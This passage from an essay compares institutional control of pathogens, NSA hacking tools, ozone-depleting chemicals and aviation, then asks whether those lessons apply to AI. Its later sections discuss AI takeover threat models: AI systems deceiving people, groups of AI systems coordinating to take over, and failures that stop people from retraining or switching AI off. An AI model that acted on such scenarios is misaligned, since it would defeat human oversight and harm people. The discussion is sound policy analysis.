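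Dangerous experiments stay paused while the guidance is late, because NIH said that the projects it had already flagged could not resume until its own rules were in place. But less dangerous projects have to wait too. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, about half of the 40 projects halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. People who think institutions restrict too much can cite these projects, though nobody knows whether the pause has prevented an accident.

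Banning an experiment does not stop people from using results that scientists have already published. In 2002 American researchers made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Governments cannot take such a sequence back, but they can watch for people who order the DNA needed to build the virus. From 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply with a new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's list. Like the experiment ban, this requirement applies to people who take federal money.

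### The hacking tools that the NSA lost

Governments also create dangerous things that can be copied without a laboratory. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, looks for software flaws that let it into foreign computers. When it finds one, the government can either tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everybody, or keep it secret and use it.

The agency kept secret one such flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

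In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA. The agency has never publicly confirmed that the tools were its own, and nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. After learning of the theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which in March 2017 fixed the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

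On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British and US governments blamed North Korea. The attack slowed within hours because Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the code, not knowing that this would stop the program from spreading.

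NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like more ransomware, but it was designed to destroy data. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military, which had aimed it at Ukraine. It soon spread to companies around the world, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

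The NSA's loss was only one cause of this harm. Both attacks came after Microsoft's fix, so many victims could have protected themselves by updating their computers. NotPetya could also use passwords stolen from infected machines to spread to some updated computers. But without EternalBlue, both programs would have needed another way to spread so fast.

Governments have a reasonable case for keeping some flaws secret, because knowing them helps to catch terrorists and watch hostile armies. The risk that somebody else finds the same flaw also seems modest. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a collection of more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is

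1 − 0.943^5 ≈ 0.25, or about 25%.

That figure leaves out thefts like that of EternalBlue. It also leaves out the risk that a target will copy a cyberweapon used against it, a risk that bombs do not pose. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used a version of an NSA tool in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tool after observing an NSA attack.

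### The number of holders

A dangerous item that many people hold is only as secure as the most careless of them. Suppose that 50 laboratories keep samples of a pathogen, and each has a 0.5% chance of letting it out in any year. Each laboratory can expect to go 200 years between escapes and may reasonably think itself safe. But the chance that at least one of them has an escape in a given year is

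1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 0.22, or about 22%.

With only two laboratories, it would be about 1%. Reducing the number of holders can therefore do more for safety than a large improvement at every site.

After the world eradicated smallpox, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two places, one in the United States and one in Russia. This is probably the best example of control over a pathogen, but it was still incomplete. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, the Soviet Union produced smallpox in large quantities for weapons. The vials in Bethesda had sat for decades in a storeroom outside the official sites.

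No confirmed laboratory accident or biological attack since the Second World War has caused a pandemic, as defenders of today's safeguards can fairly point out. A pathogen is also harder to use than stolen software, because growing it and keeping it alive take skill and equipment. But Soviet leaders hid an enormous biological weapons programme for years, so the lack of known disasters in secretive countries is weak evidence that their laboratories are safe.

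The damage from an escape also depends on how quickly people can respond. Microsoft could protect computers all over the world from WannaCry with one fix, though only if their owners installed it. A new vaccine takes months or years to develop, and then it has to be given to people one by one. In Beijing in 2004, health workers had to deal with 747 people who might have been exposed to SARS. They stopped the outbreak, partly because people with SARS rarely infect others before they are obviously ill.

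## Ozone, aviation and restraint: where institutions succeeded, and at what cost

The control of ozone-depleting chemicals and the safety of passenger flights are probably the best evidence that institutions can manage a dangerous technology well. Both took decades of work, and neither is complete. Institutions have also held back some promising technologies almost entirely, and critics think many people have died as a result.

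### From a warning to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators in the 1930s. Companies later also used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, dates the first signal for action to 1974, though it notes that some people think scientists missed earlier clues.

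Manufacturers disputed the theory. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if the evidence showed they were harmful. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs, and companies that made spray products switched to pumps and other gases, which often cost less. Other uses of CFCs kept growing.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the loss, and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence grew. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

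The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the warning about ozone loss, and after the damage was visible. This fits Muehlhauser's hopeful argument that leaders act on clear signals, but in this case they could wait because ozone loss does its harm slowly and the atmosphere can repair it.

### Why countries joined and companies gave way

Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for a rich country whatever its rivals did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the United States would spend about $21 billion and gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, if it followed the Montreal Protocol and no other country did. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a cautious competitor loses because a rival gains from its caution.

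Poorer countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them other reasons to join. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either. A country that stayed out kept its cheap chemicals but lost more trading partners as more countries joined. From 1990, the Multilateral Fund also paid developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

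DuPont called for international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit, because a ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that it was well placed to sell. Stigler's theory allows for companies to support rules out of self-interest, and this one also protected the public.

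Some of the first substitutes for CFCs still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. Others, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), did not damage ozone but were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments added the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to cut them too. Worldwide production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

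### The return of CFC-11

Governments reported that production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had almost stopped by 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues published air measurements showing that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012 because someone was making the gas illegally.

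The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

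The treaty worked in this case because chlorine in the air can reveal a violation wherever the factory is. Even so, six years passed before anyone published evidence of the violation, and nobody ever located the source of the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world had no monitoring stations nearby. The Soviet biological weapons programme left no comparable trace in the air except when there was an accident.

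*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up while making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% leaks out. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that Reimann and colleagues put the true figure at about 3.6%, roughly seven times as much. This use of the chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues estimate that the leaks will delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, also differ from the amounts that countries report, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

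### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. If current policies continue, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These projections are from the latest full official assessment, in 2022, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

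The ozone hole's size in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds over the Antarctic. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), said it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting substances as it did in 2000. The same report gives the 2070s as the expected time of recovery, slightly later than the 2022 assessment did.

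A presentation for CHE (2013), a network on health and the environment, cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs would prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Such figures depend on models, because nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing.

The treaty still needs money. Its members gave the Multilateral Fund a record $965 million for 2024–2026 but agreed on only $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The new amount is 28% lower, and a little over half of the lowest amount EIA thought developing countries would need under its main scenarios.

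### How flying became safe

A passenger who boarded an airliner in the early 1970s was about 39 times as likely to die on the flight as one who did so around 2020. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk worldwide in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024):

| Period | Chance of dying on one flight |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
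| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

At the latest death rate, someone who took 100 flights a year for fifty years would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of dying in a crash. Most people would call that acceptable, so aviation's safeguards are adequate when judged by total risk over time. The risk is still much higher in some poorer countries.

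Airline deaths vary a lot from year to year because crashes are so rare. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board in 40.6 million flights in 2024. The toll was higher in 2025, when the crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad and a collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington killed 305 people aboard the two airliners.

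Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator to certify the design as safe. No single failure may bring the aircraft down, and any combination of failures that could do so must have a chance of only about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators also license the factory, the airline, the mechanics and the pilots.

European guidance explains where this number came from. Experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them:

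(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 was arbitrary. These calculations are also unreliable if their assumptions are wrong, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed.

After an aviation accident, investigators look for causes, and international rules say their purpose should be to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliner model, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. British engineers put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure to simulate flights, until the metal cracked at the corner of a window. They published the result, and other manufacturers used it in their designs.

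In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, but it cannot change the rules itself.

Aviation also learns from mistakes that hurt nobody. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

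The FAA then set up a national system for reporting errors, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, unless they involve crimes or accidents. Sagan found that people who worked with nuclear weapons often hid or misreported errors to avoid blame, and the aviation system removes much of the reason to do so.

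Researchers cannot determine exactly how much of the improvement came from each of these safeguards. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and better radar, weather forecasts and simulators also helped. But engineers and regulators chose many of these changes because of what they had learned from investigations and reports.

### Three technologies that people held back

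AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and held back. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses the lessons, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises the cases:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What restrained it |
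|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protests and past accidents |
| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards that take the blame for harm |

Each range spans a factor of ten, so these are only rough orders of magnitude. The discussion's figures sometimes differ from the summary's. For example, the discussion puts the annual cost of restricting nuclear power in some countries at tens of billions of dollars.

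Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost only $1–10 billion a year. Most climate scientists avoided the subject for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Small campaign groups have since stopped outdoor experiments. Opponents argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but doing so would require experiments.

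The benefits are equally unproven, so the figure in the table is the value of something that might not work. The particles could also damage the ozone layer, a risk the 2026 ozone assessment covers.

Nuclear power spread widely after the 1950s, but many countries later slowed or stopped it, and Italy banned it. AI Impacts claims that safety rules in the United States increased the cost of building a plant tenfold. Technologies usually become cheaper as people build more of them, as nuclear plants did until about 1970. After that, companies built fewer plants and tested fewer small designs, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

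In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This can show much sooner whether the vaccine works, because researchers don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, but the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month.

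Social norms made these restraints much stronger. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined, and doctors would probably also refuse to work with it. Past disasters help to maintain such norms. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

But AI Impacts gives a major reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting temptation. The benefits were often spread across the public, and it is unclear who could have collected them. A power company earns nothing from reducing deaths from air pollution. Pfizer could probably have sold about as many vaccine doses if approval had come two months earlier or later. AI Impacts therefore cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The cases show that institutions can forgo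 an enormous benefit to society, but they are much weaker evidence that institutions can restrain a company that expects to keep the profits.

### The argument that institutions restrict too much

People who think institutions are too cautious can cite the same cases. They complain that officials count the harm a technology might do but ignore the harm of going without it.

Officials have a personal reason to behave this way. Suppose a new medicine has a 95% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people. Approving it would save 900 lives on average (950 minus 50). But if it goes wrong, the victims' families will blame the official who approved it. If the official rejects it, most of the people who die will never know it could have saved them.

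Nuclear power is one of the critics' best examples. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including the victims of Chernobyl and Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal had replaced much of the power lost when Germany shut down reactors after Fukushima, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the largest estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and waste were much smaller.

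Regulation may not explain the whole decline of nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that US electricity companies were already pulling back from nuclear power before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. High inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules could still have added to the costs that drove companies away, so the US case is less clear than Germany's, where the government ordered the plants to close.

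Vaccine trials are the other leading example. The benefits of speed were huge, and thousands of people volunteered to risk deliberate infection. But Pfizer's final trial lasted only from late July to early November 2020, which limits how much time a challenge trial could have saved. Researchers also had to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and the first British volunteers did not receive it until March 2021. Trials in healthy young people would have given little evidence of whether a vaccine protected the old. Supporters of challenge trials can reply that the preparations could have started much sooner, and that saving even two weeks would have mattered when thousands of people were dying every day.

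Regulators sometimes count the harm a precaution could cause. The NTSB wanted airlines to stop letting infants sit on their parents' laps. The FAA decided in 2005 not to require a separate seat, because some families would drive to avoid buying another ticket, and driving is far more dangerous than flying.

### Four false alarms out of 88

If institutions often restrict harmless things, there should be many examples. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had acted on a danger that did not exist. They drew on an earlier count from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

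They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. A case counted only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, and the disease didn't.
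- In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which scientists wrongly believed could cause cancer in people.
- It was slow to let companies use radiation to kill germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that led to no regulation, cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks, or cases in which removing one danger would have created another. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. US regulators reduced the permitted amount rather than banning nitrites, and they required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction.

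The agency concludes that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, attacked this conclusion in an article published by Cambridge Network. It complained that the definition of a false alarm excluded any scare that had not yet led to regulation, and that the judgment of "high confidence" was subjective. It also said the chapter treated the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an open question. But the chapter says that large studies found no link, and it excludes the case because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

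A more serious problem is that the definition of a false alarm excludes rules that reduce a real but small risk while causing disproportionate harm, which is what critics say restrictions on nuclear power and challenge trials do. Reactors can melt down and infected volunteers can fall ill, so neither restriction could count as a false alarm, however many deaths it caused.

The count would also rise from four to about 33 of the 88 if all the unsettled cases proved harmless and regulators had acted in each. And because the 88 were a collection of complaints, four out of 88 is not the share of all regulations that are mistaken. Comparing the count with ignored warnings is also unreliable, since the agency chose most of its other case studies because somebody had ignored a warning.

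The study does show that many lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable, because about a third of the examples were real dangers. For the earlier volume, the agency's editors had asked industry representatives to suggest needless precautions, but received no suitable examples. In two of the four false alarms, the response was to plant extra corn or offer a vaccine, neither of which restricted a technology. But the swine flu vaccination campaign reached about 40 million people, and some died from side effects.

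### The conditions behind the successes

Ozone protection and aviation share several conditions that made success easier:

| Condition | CFCs | Passenger flights |
|---|---|---|
| People can see or measure the harm | Satellites and ground stations measured the ozone hole | Crashes make the news and leave wreckage |
| There are few producers | A small number of chemical companies made CFCs | Two companies build most large jets |
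| Safety is affordable | Substitutes were soon available | Millions of passengers share the cost |
| Regulators do not profit from approval | Environmental agencies sold no CFCs | Investigators do not sell aircraft or tickets |
| People can survive failures and learn from them | Damage was slow and mostly reversible | Even the worst crash kills hundreds of people, not millions |

Comparing ozone with climate change helps show which of these factors mattered. The same governments negotiated over both problems, and scientists can measure carbon dioxide as precisely as CFCs. But almost every business uses fossil fuels, and for a long time the substitutes were expensive. So the small number of CFC producers and the cheap substitutes explain the success on ozone better than diplomatic skill does.

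Airlines became safe without a cheap substitute, so cheap substitutes are not always essential. Airlines had a strong commercial reason to spend money on safety, since frightened passengers stay at home and aircraft are expensive to replace. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers.

The importance of regulators' independence is harder to judge. Until 1996, US law required the FAA to promote air travel as well as make it safe, and flying became much safer during those years. Independence may matter more for investigators, who sometimes have to say that the regulator was at fault.

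Two successes are too few to test a list of conditions drawn up afterwards. Nuclear weapons meet two of the conditions, because few countries make them and everybody can see the harm they do, but it is still doubtful whether their safeguards are adequate. They fail the last condition, which is that enough people survive each failure to learn from it. Aviation met that condition, and reached its present safety through the study of thousands of accidents.

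## Whether past experience carries over to AI

The record of nuclear weapons, pathogens and aircraft is a guide to AI only if the conditions that shaped it also hold for AI. Researchers have studied this question most closely for nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, combining terms such as "arms control" with "artificial intelligence," and then checked their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI, dealt seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria favour authors who find the nuclear comparison useful, so the review shows how they use it but not how many experts reject it.

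The authors draw on nuclear history in four areas:

- the early years, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and tried to control it
- strategy between rivals, including a proposal that countries deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres it would need
- international bodies and treaties, especially an "IAEA for AI" modelled on the nuclear inspectorate
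- safety rules within a country, such as making developers prove that risks are below a set limit.

The "IAEA for AI" receives the most criticism. Inspectors can account for uranium more easily than for software that private companies write and change every few months. Countries also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Most of the scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

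Secrecy is also a weak safeguard. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that a leading AI project cannot put off its safety work until just before it succeeds, because its main ideas would leak and its rivals would be too close behind to leave it much time.

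Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also valuable. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance, and rivals may see an AI plan that favours the current leader in the same way. This is a good defence of the comparison for people who design policies, but knowing that one plan would fail doesn't show how likely institutions are to find one that works.

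Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, would drop the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, that none of its ingredients is as easy to withhold as plutonium, and that its value grows gradually, whereas even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position. They prefer governance models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. However, they concede that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a sudden and lasting advantage.

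### AI beside three older technologies

AI resembles each of the older technologies in some respects:

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Aircraft | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How visible are the makers? | Fuel plants are large and hard to hide | A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory | Very visible | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| How many are there? | Nine countries | Many laboratories, and nobody has a full count | Two companies build most large jets | About five leading developers, with others months behind |
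| How easily can others copy it? | With great difficulty | Easily, given a sample and some skill | With great difficulty | A finished model copies like any other file |
| How long does warning precede harm? | Years for a new arsenal, minutes for an attack | Days or weeks in an outbreak | Often years, through reports of small faults | Unknown, perhaps months |
| Who holds the expertise? | Governments and their contractors | Universities, companies and governments | Manufacturers, airlines and regulators | Mostly private companies |
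| Can one failure be fatal to humanity? | Possibly, through all-out war | Possibly, through an engineered pandemic | No | Disputed |

The number of AI makers depends on how far behind the leaders a maker can be and still count. Companies keep closed models on their own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model, a file of the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

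The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the delay is almost twice as long as the public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. If this pattern continues, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one within a year.

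Computing power is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although its data do not cover every owner. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the leading models in the database it analyses.

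The companies that build AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. A government that wanted to stop a developer could therefore act through the companies that rent it the hardware. But another Epoch AI analysis found that the top developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, leaving plenty for others to rent.

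### Learning from crashes

The aviation industry could learn from crashes because none of them threatened humanity. Pessimists about AI doubt that people will be able to learn from AI failures in the same way.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that people need to learn from 100 accidents before a technology is safe, and that a share q of accidents are so bad that nobody can recover. The chance of getting through all 100 is (1 − q)^100:

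| Share of accidents that are unrecoverable | Chance of surviving all 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% |

Humanity could recover from any aviation accident, so it could keep learning from them for as long as it needed. If even a small share of AI accidents were impossible to recover from, trial and error would be a dangerous way to learn.

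Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares superintelligent AI to a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so engineers could not correct the error. People plan to fix AI by retraining it or switching it off, and an AI failure that left them unable to do either would be just as hard to undo.

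In Yudkowsky's other examples, experience was a poor guide. France built the Maginot Line after studying the First World War, and left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals expected to have time to reinforce it. German troops came through before they could do so in 1940, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France still had no time to learn from it and rebuild its defences.

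### Small failures first

Like Christiano, the safety researcher Sam Marks thinks small failures may come first. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, he says AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Researchers could then study deception while it is still easy to catch. The accidents of 2026 were also survivable.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) says that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real thing. He defines the critical moment for AI as the point when AI systems could take over the world if they tried, after which people rely on the systems not trying.

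A single AI system might never be able to take over if others stay strong enough to stop it. Carlsmith thinks it will be harder to keep a group of AI systems from reaching that point. If people need AI systems to guard against other AI systems, both groups together might be able to take over. One protection would be to keep them from coordinating.

In the calculation above, optimists expect most of the 100 lessons to come while q is close to zero because AI is too weak to do unrecoverable harm. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from weak systems, but he doubts they will learn enough, since methods that work on them may fail on smarter systems, as Wei Dai also warned. Readers who argued about his essay largely saw the disagreement the same way. His historical examples can't settle the disagreement, because they show that learning sometimes falls short but don't show how often it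 would for AI.

Researchers can test part of the question now by checking whether a safety method developed on one generation of models works on the next without changes. If it does, that supports the optimists, while needing a new method for each generation would support the pessimists. Neither result would be conclusive, because tests on models too weak to take over cannot show how a stronger model would behave.

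The speed of AI progress also matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if progress accelerates sharply, institutions won't have time for slow trial and error. Airlines had decades to learn from each generation of aircraft. Lessons from a small AI failure are much less useful if developers have already replaced the model by the time investigators understand what went wrong.

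### Chips that governments can count

The best reason for optimism is that training a leading model takes rare chips and enormous amounts of electricity. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. A site that uses even a fraction of that power is hard to hide.

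*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these facts to build a "pause button" for AI. Governments would register chips, check who buys them, and require hardware designed not to work in training runs above a set size. The paper acknowledges that some of the necessary hardware isn't ready. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

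Chips are harder to control than uranium. Horowitz and Kahn note that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nuclear programmes also have a sharp line between civil and military work, which AI lacks. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into computers.

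Counting chips also does nothing to recover a model's weights after a company publishes them or a thief steals them, because no inspector can find every copy. The chip supply still limits how many copies a thief can run at once, which matters for a cyberattack on thousands of targets but much less for someone who needs the answer to a single dangerous question.

Training a capable model also takes less computing power than it used to. The EU and others have used or proposed thresholds based on the number of calculations in a training run, commonly 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, just over a quarter as many, to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of capability, against 126 for GPT-4. A fixed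 threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 but missed Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi K2.5 is much more capable.

A run that size doesn't need a conspicuous site. If an Nvidia H100 chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them would finish it in

5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 14.5 million seconds, or about 168 days.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million of these chips. The calculation understates what a newcomer would need, because developers also run many experiments before the final training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would bring more organisations under the rules and make them harder to monitor.

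### Which lessons still apply

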